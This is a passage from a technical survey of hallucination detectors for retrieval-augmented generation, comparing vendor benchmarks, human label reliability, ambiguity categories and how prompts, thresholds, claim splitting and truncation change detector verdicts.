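Some comparisons run commercial tools on the same answers. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* (2026) tests seven tools, including the company's own, using PlaceboBench, a set of 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from European Medicines Agency documents, producing 483 answers. People marked and reviewed the unsupported text, but Blue Guardrails' description of the data doesn't include who they were.

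Blue Guardrails' own tool was right on 94.4% of the answers. The six rival tools ranged from 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) to 62.3% (Amazon Bedrock Guardrails), with Ragas second among them at 62.0% using GPT-5.2 as its judge. About 45% of the answers counted as hallucinated, so passing every answer would have scored about 55%, slightly more than HHEM.

The accuracy figures may understate how well some rival detectors work. For HHEM, Ragas and Bedrock, Blue Guardrails chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the test answers. This usually raises a detector's scores, but here it could have lowered accuracy. Flagging every answer in this set gives an F1 of 0.62 and an accuracy of 45%, so a weak detector can get its best F1 by flagging too many answers, which moves its accuracy towards 45%. Azure's tool could not handle long sources and ran on only 294 answers, so its result is not strictly comparable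 with the others.

The gap was larger for locating errors. Azure, Google and MiniCheck had F1 scores of 22% to 24%, compared with 92.3% for Blue Guardrails. MiniCheck judges whole sentences and may have lost points where the annotators marked only a few words. A company that designs both a detector and a test is also likely to define errors the same way in both. The 94.4% result needs to be confirmed on answers that someone else has chosen and labelled.

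In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana and Mueller (2025) compared HHEM, two other trained models (Prometheus and Lynx), a GPT-4o mini judge and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). Their employer, Cleanlab, makes TLM, which combines a model's assessment of its own answer with token probabilities and agreement between samples. TLM also ran on GPT-4o mini, and it was among the top two detectors on all six datasets, which cover finance, medicine, Wikipedia passages and general explanations. The paper version of the study (Sardana, 2025) lists a university affiliation for Sardana but links to code that Cleanlab hosts.

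This test measures whether detectors find incorrect answers, not unfaithful ones. If the search returns the outdated page about the Vantaa plant and the model copies its headcount of 180, HHEM should pass the answer as faithful, and the test would count that as a mistake. The test may suit TLM better, because TLM can use signs of the model's uncertainty. Sardana and Mueller left out Lynx's results on four datasets that had been part of its training data, and dropped other datasets after finding many labelling errors. Both decisions are reasonable, but Sardana and Mueller work for a vendor, which may have an interest in the results.

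Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own detector first, with a score of 0.766. MiniCheck is second at 0.752, and the tools from Microsoft, Vectara and Google score between 0.496 and 0.648.

AIMultiple, an industry analysis firm, compared Weave from Weights & Biases, Arize Phoenix, and Opik from Comet, none of which it sells. In *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, Ermut gave the tools 50 questions with source texts, and each question had a correct answer and a fabricated one. For example, one correct answer places a company's headquarters in Delhi, and the fabricated one gives Mumbai. AIMultiple checked the correct and fabricated labels by hand. The page dates from June 2026, but Ermut had reported the same figures in December 2025.

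| Tool | Accuracy | Fabricated answers missed, out of 50 | Correct answers flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave | 91% | 7 | 2 |
| Phoenix | 90% | 8 | 2 |
| Opik | 72% | 28 | 0 |

Weave and Phoenix differ by a single answer. Ermut suggests that Opik flags errors only when its confidence is high, but different judge models could also explain the gap, and the test description doesn't list them. All the errors were induced, so Weave's 91% is a poor guide to how it would handle subtler natural errors.

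| Test | Who ran it | What the company sells | Source of the labels | Own product | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaceboBench comparison | Blue Guardrails | a detector | unnamed human annotators | 94.4% accuracy | 62.3% |
| Sardana and Mueller | Cleanlab | TLM | existing datasets | top two on all six datasets | varies by dataset |
| *AI Guardrails Index* | Guardrails AI | a detector | not stated with the results | 0.766 | 0.752 |
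| Ermut | AIMultiple | none of the tools tested | answers written as correct or fabricated, then checked by hand | none | 91% accuracy |

### What the error counts reveal about disagreement

None of these four tests includes a figure for how often two tools gave the same verdict on the same answer. However, the error counts limit how often they could have disagreed, because two yes-or-no verdicts differ only when one is right and the other is wrong. Weave missed 7 fabricated answers and Opik missed 28, so they disagreed on at least 21 fabricated answers (if Opik missed all 7 that Weave did) and at most 35 (if they had no misses in common). They also disagreed on the 2 correct answers that only Weave flagged.

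| Pair | Fewest possible disagreements, out of 100 | Most possible | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave and Phoenix | 1 | 19 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Weave and Opik | 23 | 37 | 0.22 to 0.51 |
| Phoenix and Opik | 22 | 38 | 0.19 to 0.53 |

Opik disagreed with each of the other two tools on more than a fifth of the answers, even though the errors were blatant and all three use a language-model judge.

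The same calculation works for newer judges. In the October 2026 test by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy, but their error rates imply that they disagreed on between 26% and 34% of the responses. For Lynx and MiniCheck on the government reports in HalluMix, the range is 43% to 55%.

When two detectors have similar accuracy and nobody publishes their separate error rates, the possible range of disagreement is too wide to be useful. Bedrock and Ragas scored 62.3% and 62.0% on PlaceboBench, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from almost none to about three quarters of the answers.

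No independent test of commercial detectors seems to publish agreement answer by answer. A company can measure agreement without human labels by running two detectors on the same answers from its own traffic. If the detectors agreed on 68% of 400 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Finding out which detector is right does require human labels, including for some of the answers on which the detectors agree, because both can be wrong.

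## Do people agree on which statements are unsupported?

Most accuracy figures for detectors depend on human labels, and careful people often disagree about whether a source supports a sentence. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds to label TRIVIA+, their set of natural errors. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. On cases with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) was 0.46.

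People agree much more when the errors are blatant. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), five people judged whether 100 model outputs were faithful to documents that each contained a planted claim. Their majority verdict matched a language-model judge's on all 100. A majority vote hides any disagreement among the five, but clear conflicts are evidently fairly easy to judge.

### Judging by overall impression

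Many test sets have one human label for a whole summary. Researchers usually assume that annotators fail a summary if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum, where one bad sentence fails the summary, or the mean, which gives partial credit. If annotators do fail a summary for one unsupported sentence, their labels should follow the minimum.

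On 644 summaries from LLM-AggreFact, human labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. For the most accurate model, the correlations were 0.24 with the mean and 0.19 with the minimum, so neither predicted the labels well. On two other sets, the mean did better for three of the five models. HaluEval's labels mostly mark which texts GPT-3.5 was instructed to write, so they are little help in studying how people judge, although Zhang and colleagues also count HaluEval as strong evidence.

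A manual check by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in the three sets with human labels. An annotator reviewed 51 of the disputed sentences and found 37 of them unfaithful. Because the summaries containing those sentences are labelled faithful, a detector that correctly flags one is scored as raising a false alarm.

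Test designers can avoid this problem by having people label each sentence and letting a program combine the labels, as Chen and colleagues did.

### RAGTruth, labelled again

RAGTruth's annotators marked individual words, so they had to look at details. Niu and colleagues reported that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses, but two people can also agree because both overlooked the same small error.

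Two later projects rechecked the labels. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually called RAGTruth++, covers 408 of the answers and summaries. Two people reviewed each one independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues covered more of the corpus, with 2,675 responses from all three tasks. They used a language model to flag the 1,546 responses where its verdicts differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged response and discussed their disagreements, leaving less than 0.5% unresolved. The team kept the original labels for the other responses after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct.

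About 35% of the test responses are unfaithful according to the original labels. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many unfaithful responses, or about 59%, and 3.1 times as many marked spans. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 responses.

Some of the new errors are plain oversights. For example, one source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the response calls him "John Doe". Others depend on how strict the reader is. One source says that Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria from, and the response calls it "a common route". Yu and colleagues count this as an unsupported generalisation, the largest group of new spans, but many readers would accept it. Part of the increase probably comes from a stricter standard. The two reviewers were also testing their own detector, which applies the same strict rule.

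The new labels could change how accurate existing detectors appear. In the October 2026 test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol raised about 500 false alarms on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Many of those alarms may have been correct, since there are more responses with newly found errors (676) than false alarms. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, had a precision of 0.907 on the new labels but a recall of only 0.545. It may have learned to miss the kinds of error that the original annotators missed.

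Researchers still use RAGTruth's original labels. *CORTEX* (2026) presents a detector that reads activations and tests it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on a second dataset that GPT-4o labelled.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

More labelling cannot settle a case in which both answers are defensible. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such cases from plain mistakes, using examples from 14 benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact.

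1. A language model discarded statements that nobody could check without more context, and a program discarded those that nearly copied the document. This left 1,749 examples, about half of them labelled as supported.
2. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each example. In 40% of cases, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
3. GPT-4o mini checked whether the models' reasoning in these cases was complete, coherent and sound. Reasoning in 344 cases passed all three checks.
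4. Two of the researchers read the reasoning in each case, decided whether it was correct and noted anything debatable. They agreed on only 52.4% of the cases at first, and went over 171 of them again.

In 117 cases, both reviewers accepted the model's reasoning and found nothing debatable, so they treated the original label as wrong. In 68 cases, both rejected the reasoning, so the model was wrong. They classed the other 159 cases as ambiguous. The corrected examples and those they had not questioned form a set called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones form GrayFacts.

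The table shows the four main kinds of ambiguity and how they apply to the Vantaa answer. The last two columns give the share of each kind accepted as supported by two detectors, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1 and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

| Kind | Share of the 159 | Why people may disagree | Vantaa example | o1 accepts | MiniCheck accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly. | none, but there would be one if the answer gave the plant's full official name | 87% | 63% |
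| Linguistic | 29.6% | The wording is vague or has several meanings. | "vehicle batteries", which may suggest cars | 81% | 49% |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from outside the document. | "in Finland" | 84% | 59% |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable. | "about 250" for 240 | 100% | 31% |

There were only 16 numerical cases, but o1 accepted all of them and MiniCheck accepted five, so the two would quite possibly disagree about "about 250". In one of the linguistic cases, a betting company deleted a tweet and said that it was a joke and "no offense was meant". According to the summary, the company had apologised, which is faithful only if the company's response counts as an apology.

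About 16% of the examples had a wrong or ambiguous label, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks. They had already removed many unclear statements in the first step, and they reviewed only cases where a model's verdict differed from the label. The first step removed an especially large share of sentences from RAG answers, including 85 of a sample of 100 from RAGTruth. One discarded RAGTruth sentence gives a star rating but refers to the thing rated only as "It", so "It employs about 250 people" would probably have been discarded too.

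### Did the clean-up favour judges?

Seo and colleagues compared nine detectors before and after the clean-up. These are the five that ranked highest afterwards, with their macro F1 as a percentage:

| Detector | Before | ClearFacts | Rank before | Rank after | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 | 8.7 |
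| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 | 30.9 |

MiniCheck, the only trained classifier among the nine, fell from second place to fifth. Its score rose by 7.8 points, while o1's rose by 12.7. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels had made the larger models look weaker than they were.

This may be partly because reviewers saw an example only if a language model had rejected the human label. Suppose 50 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong. A judge and a classifier each dispute 30 of them, but only 10 of those are the same. If reviewers correct just the 30 that the judge disputed, the judge gains 30 correct verdicts. The classifier gains 10 and loses 20, because it had agreed with 20 of those labels. The judge ends up four percentage points further ahead. If reviewers corrected all 50, each detector would gain 30 and lose 20, so the gap between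 them would stay the same.

Removing ambiguous cases has a similar effect. Each case in GrayFacts was included because a language model disagreed with its label, so models that make similar judgments will score badly on it. This is probably why o1 scored only 9.4, far worse than guessing. The selection alone could produce such low scores, although Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. Removing these cases from the test therefore raises language models' scores the most.

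The reviewers also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. Their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but not to trust it fully.

Some evidence suggests the bias is limited. The reviewers rejected the model's reasoning in 68 cases, and Seo and colleagues left the four models that had found the candidates out of the ranking. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that few bad labels remained among the examples they didn't inspect. But the ranked models had the same instructions as those four, and some were closely related to them. A fairer test would also have people review the labels that differ from MiniCheck's. Until someone does this, the drop from second to fifth is weak evidence that judges are better than classifiers.

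### Nine examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues also gave the judges nine worked examples, three for each possible verdict. This raised the ClearFacts scores of 11 of the 12 language models. The score for o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest result, and GPT-4o's rose from 83.3 to 87.3. With four other sets of examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples mattered little.

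The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples allowed the judge to accept a statement that the document strongly implied, even if it didn't explicitly support it. The prompt with examples required the judge to reject a statement if any information was missing from the document. With this prompt, o1 accepted 53% of the ambiguous cases that needed outside knowledge, down from 84%. A company could try the stricter instruction alone first, since examples make every prompt longer.

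MiniCheck did worst on statements that required several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues therefore trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ANLI and 25,200 synthetic examples of this kind. It scored 83.8 on ClearFacts, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck.

### Seven categories instead of two

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give unclear cases their own labels from the start. Their test set, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of passages used in *FaithBench*. Some of the summaries are by newer models, including GPT-5. The categories run from most to least faithful:

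| Category | Meaning | Example about the Vantaa plant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The source states it in equivalent words. | "The plant opened in 2011." | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | It follows from the source, which doesn't state it. | "The plant makes vehicle batteries." | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | It follows only with the help of outside knowledge. | "The plant, in Finland, opened in 2011." | 9% |
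| No-Fact | It makes no factual claim. | "Would you like to learn more?" | the rest |
| Ambiguous | Different readings belong in different categories. | "The plant employs about 250 people." | under 1% |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports it. | "The plant has a staff canteen." | 12% |
| Contradicting | The source rules it out. | "The plant opened in 2001." | about 3% |

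The Out-Dependent category replaces a question of taste with one that annotators can research. A sentence is Out-Dependent if the source alone does not entail it, but the source and outside knowledge together do. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call the summary fully supported, and other readers would need to look up what the jacket means, but both can accept the label Out-Dependent.

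Ding and colleagues consider *FaithBench*'s "benign" and "questionable" labels too vague because they depend on what a reader finds acceptable. But their own scheme also requires judgment. One passage reports that Turkey insists a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary says the airspace was Syrian. *FaithBench*'s annotators all marked the summary's sentence as an unwanted error. Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because of the word "its", although most readers would probably take "its" to mean Turkey's.

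The two projects also differ on the main source of uncertainty. Outside knowledge accounts for nearly all the unclear sentences in VeriGray but only a fifth of those in GrayFacts. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. If a document gives only a surname and the statement gives the full name, Seo and colleagues call the problem contextual, while Ding and colleagues would look up the name and call the sentence Out-Dependent.

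Ding and colleagues left the unclear sentences and the sentences without facts out of their main test of detectors. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Unfaithful sentences caught, out of 300 | Faithful sentences flagged, out of about 1,510 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 216 | 72 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 213 | 92 | 82.5% |
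| DeepSeek-R1 | 194 | 91 | 79.3% |
| Lynx 70B | 116 | 98 | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 77 | 62 | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64 | 7 | 60.4% |

GPT-5 has an advantage here because it was one of five models whose disagreement with a label led the annotators to review it, and this review covered the clear cases that the main test depends on. The retrieved pages were ones the annotators had saved as evidence, which is more help than a detector would normally get. Even so, the labels alone are unlikely to explain MiniCheck's low recall, which shows that clear cases can still be hard for a detector.

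Judges rarely recognised Out-Dependent sentences, even though the prompt defined the category. They classed most of these sentences as supported, perhaps because they unknowingly relied on what they had learned in training. o3-mini treated *FaithBench*'s benign summaries in much the same way.

The finer categories can still help decide which sentences people should check. If a company accepted only the sentences that GPT-5, given the web pages, labeled Explicitly-Supported, it would accept more than 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of the accepted ones would be unfaithful. People could then review the rest.

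### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have a language model label the test answers. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects scores on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same verdicts against human labels, labels from a language model, and human labels with 15% flipped at random. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Human labels | Model's labels | 15% flipped at random |
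|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge with automatically improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The four detectors score within 0.03 of each other against human labels. Against the model's labels, the judge with three examples looks nearly perfect and leads the fine-tuned detector by 0.22. Random mistakes lower every score by 0.04 to 0.08 and move the fine-tuned detector from last place to first, though only 0.013 then separates the four.

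The model's labels were right on 74.9% of the answers, exactly the accuracy of the judge without examples, so they seem to have come from that judge. Adding three examples to its prompt changed few of the labels, so the 0.929 mainly measures how closely the judge's labels with examples match its labels without them.

The judge with examples was right on 73.8% of the answers, and the model's labels were right on 74.9%. The two matched on 93.0% of the answers and differed on 7.0%. When they differed, exactly one was right, so both were right on (73.8 + 74.9 − 7.0) / 2 = 70.9% of the answers and both were wrong on 22.1%. Those shared errors count as correct in the test with model-made labels.

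Mistakes by people had less effect. With the final human labels, the judge with examples scored 0.692. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of those labels with ones from annotators who had disagreed with them. The judge's score fell to 0.682 when all the replacements came from a few annotators, and to 0.636 when they came from annotators chosen at random.

Poor training labels can also make a detector worse. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on human labels fell from 0.663 to 0.643 when the language model produced its training labels.

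### Strict and lenient rules

A strict rule accepts a statement only if the source supports it, while a lenient rule also allows harmless common knowledge. "The plant makes vehicle batteries" follows from the source, so it passes under both rules. The detail "in Finland" is common knowledge that doesn't follow from the source, so it passes only under the lenient rule.

A strict rule lets anyone check an answer against its documents. Yu and colleagues consider this a requirement for any system that a company has to audit. The rule also shows when a system answers from memory.

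A strict detector raises many alarms about harmless additions. In VeriGray, about 15% of sentences are fabricated or contradict the source, and another 9% are Out-Dependent, so a perfectly accurate strict detector would raise three alarms about true additions for every five about real errors. Reviewers who see many alarms about true additions may start to ignore the ones about real errors.

A lenient rule is closer to how people write and read summaries, but someone has to decide which knowledge is common and check that it is correct. A judge that accepts "in Finland" from memory might also accept a false addition. As a compromise, the TRIVIA+ annotation guidelines let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. If an answer identified Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer and the article gave only the name Docter, annotators had to mark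 the sentence "not mentioned". The guidelines don't cover the locations of cities, so annotators could still disagree about whether "in Finland" is supported.

Which rule suits a use depends mostly on the harm that a plausible addition could do.

| Use | Better rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a contract, price or company policy | strict | What is usually true may be wrong for this customer. |
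| Summaries of patients' records | strict | A doctor may assume that an added detail comes from the record. |
| Testing whether a RAG system uses its documents | strict | A correct answer from memory can hide a failed search. |
| News summaries for the public | lenient | Background helps readers, and they can easily check it. |
| Explaining a technical document to beginners | lenient | The explanation has to include definitions that the document leaves out. |

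A company with several of these uses can label its answers once if annotators give true additions their own category, as in VeriGray. The company can then decide for each use whether to count them as errors.

Neither rule covers whether 240 can be reported as "about 250", because rounding involves no outside knowledge. The annotators and the judge need a separate instruction for rounding, such as accepting a rounded number if it is within 5% of the original. The Vantaa answer is off by 4.2%, so it would pass.

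## What changes a detector's verdict on the same answer?

Even when clear rules about rounding and outside knowledge settle what should count as an error, a detector can reverse its verdict if someone changes its prompt, threshold or the amount of text it judges at once. In the most useful controlled comparison, Tamber and colleagues ran the same models on the same labelled summaries and varied the prompt and the unit of text each model judged.

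### The prompt

They gave each judge three prompts. The Ragas prompt has the judge check a list of claims, the FACTS prompt has it label each sentence, and the prompt from Luo and colleagues has it reason step by step before giving one verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| Judge | RAGTruth summaries: Ragas | FACTS | Luo | FaithBench: Ragas | FACTS | Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
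| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 74.6 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 58.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.3 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 58.3 |

GPT-4o scores 9.4 points higher on RAGTruth with its best prompt than with its worst. If half the summaries were faithful and half unfaithful, that gap would mean at least nine of every 100 verdicts changed. Part of the gap comes from splitting the summary into claims, which only the Ragas prompt requires. With the other two prompts, the model judges the summary as a whole, and the scores differ by 2.5 points.

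No prompt is best on every benchmark. Luo's prompt gave GPT-4o and o3-mini their highest scores on RAGTruth and their lowest on FaithBench. Changing the prompt can also change which judge scores higher. On RAGTruth, Llama scores 4.3 points higher than GPT-4o with the Ragas prompt but 3.8 points lower with Luo's.

Changing what the prompt counts as an error can have a much larger effect. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had judges use two prompts to compare answers to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. Suppose the question is when the Vantaa plant opened, the reference is "2011" and the model replies "It opened in 2011, in Finland." Under the first prompt, the judge had to decide whether the reference supported the answer, so a strict judge would flag "in Finland". Under the second, the judge was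 supposed to flag only contradictions and false details.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both 2026 models, judged the same 300 answers from Mistral 7B under each prompt. A human annotator had marked 153 of the answers as factually wrong. The last column is calculated from the published error counts.

| What the prompt counts as an error | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Answers on which the two disagreed |
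|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the reference doesn't support | 297 | 163 | 134 to 140 |
| Contradictions and false details | 176 | 157 | 19 to 101 |

GPT-5.4 may not have judged badly under the first prompt, since a reference of a few words supports very little. Claude seems to have read the same instruction more loosely. A more precise criterion brought the two much closer together. With GPT-5 mini, Valjakka and colleagues found that the criterion made the difference, not the prompt's length or structure. But a clearer prompt doesn't help every judge. Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers under the second prompt.

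Wording matters less if the software keeps the judge's probability instead of a yes or no. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including six for hallucination. Tailoring the question to a benchmark raised AUROC by only 0.006 over a generic question, which is within the margin of error. If rewording a prompt without changing its criterion mostly shifts scores up or down together, it will change many yes-or-no verdicts but barely affect the ranking of answers, and so the AUROC.

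### Whole summaries or single claims

On FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 52.6% when it judged whole summaries and 66.7% when it judged them claim by claim. The published scores imply roughly these counts:

| What HHEM judged | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 396 | Faithful summaries flagged, out of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summaries | 30 | 5 |
| Single claims | 237 | 54 |

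HHEM passed nearly everything when it read whole summaries. It gives the whole summary one score, so a summary with one wrong detail among many correct ones still looks mostly supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the same fault in its error analysis, where a model accepted statements with several parts based on partial evidence. Splitting the summary isolates the wrong detail but also causes more false alarms.

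On RAGTruth summaries, however, splitting the text into claims lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's score from 79.4% to 73.3%. If a quarter of those summaries are unfaithful, its scores imply that splitting raised the share of errors caught from about 75% to about 92%, but also raised the share of faithful summaries flagged from about 16% to about 45%. Splitting made both detectors stricter, which helped HHEM because it had been far too lenient on FaithBench, but hurt MiniCheck because it already had a reasonable balance between catching errors and flagging faithful summaries.

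Whether splitting an answer into claims helps depends on the dataset as well as the detector. All seven classifiers that Tamber and colleagues tested, including MiniCheck, did better on FaithBench when the text was split into claims, but five of them did worse with splitting on AggreFact, a set of summaries by older models. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model that checks the claims.

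Bad splitting is probably not the main cause of the extra false alarms. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, and 13 others needed context to make sense. A company can also train the splitter to produce claims that suit a particular checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that this has raised macro F1 by up to 6.24 points.

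### The threshold

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how moving a threshold changes individual verdicts. They used Qwen 2.5 32B to estimate the probability that the source supported each of 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers, and flagged every claim whose probability fell below the threshold.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Marked as errors by RAGTruth's annotators | Not marked |
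|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 changed the verdict on 1,265 claims, 18% of the total. The annotators marked only 146 of these as errors. But the original RAGTruth labels missed many errors, so some of the other 1,119 flags may be right.

The same threshold can also be stricter for one task than for another. The median probability of support was 0.97 for claims in summaries but 0.56 for claims in answers to questions. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flagged 34% of the claims in summaries and 50% of the claims in answers.

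Setting a detector to raise few false alarms also makes it miss many hallucinations. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Lynx classifier that reasons before giving its verdict. At the default threshold, it caught 82.9% of hallucinated answers, averaged over six datasets, and wrongly flagged 17.3% of faithful ones. When they tightened the threshold to allow false alarms on only 1% of faithful answers, it caught 35.4% of hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, the share it caught fell from 75.6% to 6.9%.

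Part of the problem seems to be that a model's confidence tends to climb towards certainty as it reasons, even when it is wrong, so a threshold can't separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts. Chegini and colleagues found that models were usually more accurate overall with reasoning but caught more at the 1% limit without it. The clearest figures come from a related task, detecting unsafe text, in which one classifier caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

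Published comparisons often assume a well-chosen threshold. *FactCG* (2025) assumes the threshold can be set to its best level for each use, on the grounds that most commercial tools now let customers tune it. A company needs labelled answers to find that level, though Guo and colleagues suggest that a few may be enough. They fitted Jev's threshold on ten labelled items per benchmark. This raised F1 where Jev had flagged too little at a threshold of 0.5, but lowered it by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

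### Text the detector never reads

Many detectors cut off text that exceeds their input limit. According to *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025), most methods based on natural language inference use small models that read at most 512 tokens. Newer models read thousands, but company documents can be longer than that.

*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector limited to 8,000 tokens with the paper's own, which reads up to 32,000. The 337 test cases averaged about 17,500 tokens, and half of the answers contained planted errors. The 8,000-token limit cut text from 95% of the cases, and the detector with that limit had a recall of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for the 32,000-token detector.

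Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A detector may well miss a contradiction if the clause that the answer contradicts has been cut off. But a claim that appears nowhere in the document is also missing from the first half, so a working detector should still flag it. The two detectors also differed in their training. On RAGTruth's short sources, the one that reads longer inputs scored lower, with an F1 for whole answers of 0.770, compared with 0.792 for LettuceDetect-large.

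A detector with a length limit can keep most source text on average but drop most of a long source. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports an audit of its detector's limits of 1,800 source tokens and 256 answer tokens. On RAGBench, a collection of RAG answers, the detector kept 94.9% of the source text on average but as little as 11.7% of the longest sources. Truncation also left 72 marked errors outside the text it scored. A company should therefore log how often its detector truncates a source or an answer.

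### Another training run, or the same judge twice

Two classifiers with the same design and training data can still differ, because training involves random choices. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama 2 detectors with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on RAGTruth, running the training five times at each size and changing only the random seed. One of the five runs failed at each size. The failed 7-billion-parameter detector produced empty output on all 20 examples the researchers inspected. They did not establish why the 13-billion-parameter run failed.

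The four usable runs of the larger model scored between 77.5 and 79.6 in F1, with a mean of 78.75. The smaller model's usable runs averaged 74.83, but the published confidence interval implies that they varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The difference between the two sizes was therefore not statistically significant. With only one run of each size, the larger model could have appeared much better, slightly better or no better than the smaller one.

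A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even without retraining. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words, and zero should in principle give the same output every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero, and gave the same verdict all ten times for only 80% of the pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that temperature zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining changes are likely caused by small numerical differences in how providers process requests. Both papers tested judgments of general answer quality, so the rates for faithfulness could differ.

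These fluctuations are small compared with the differences between judges. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three open models the same prompt and the same 916 answers, in which a program had already rewritten or removed unsupported claims. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged unsupported content in 65% of the answers, Llama 3.1 70B in 71% and Gemma 2 27B in 98%. Qwen and Gemma must have disagreed on at least 298 answers. The judges had to list unsupported phrases, and an answer failed if they listed even one, so a judge that lists phrases slightly too readily will fail almost every answer.

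### Showing the judge how people labelled other answers

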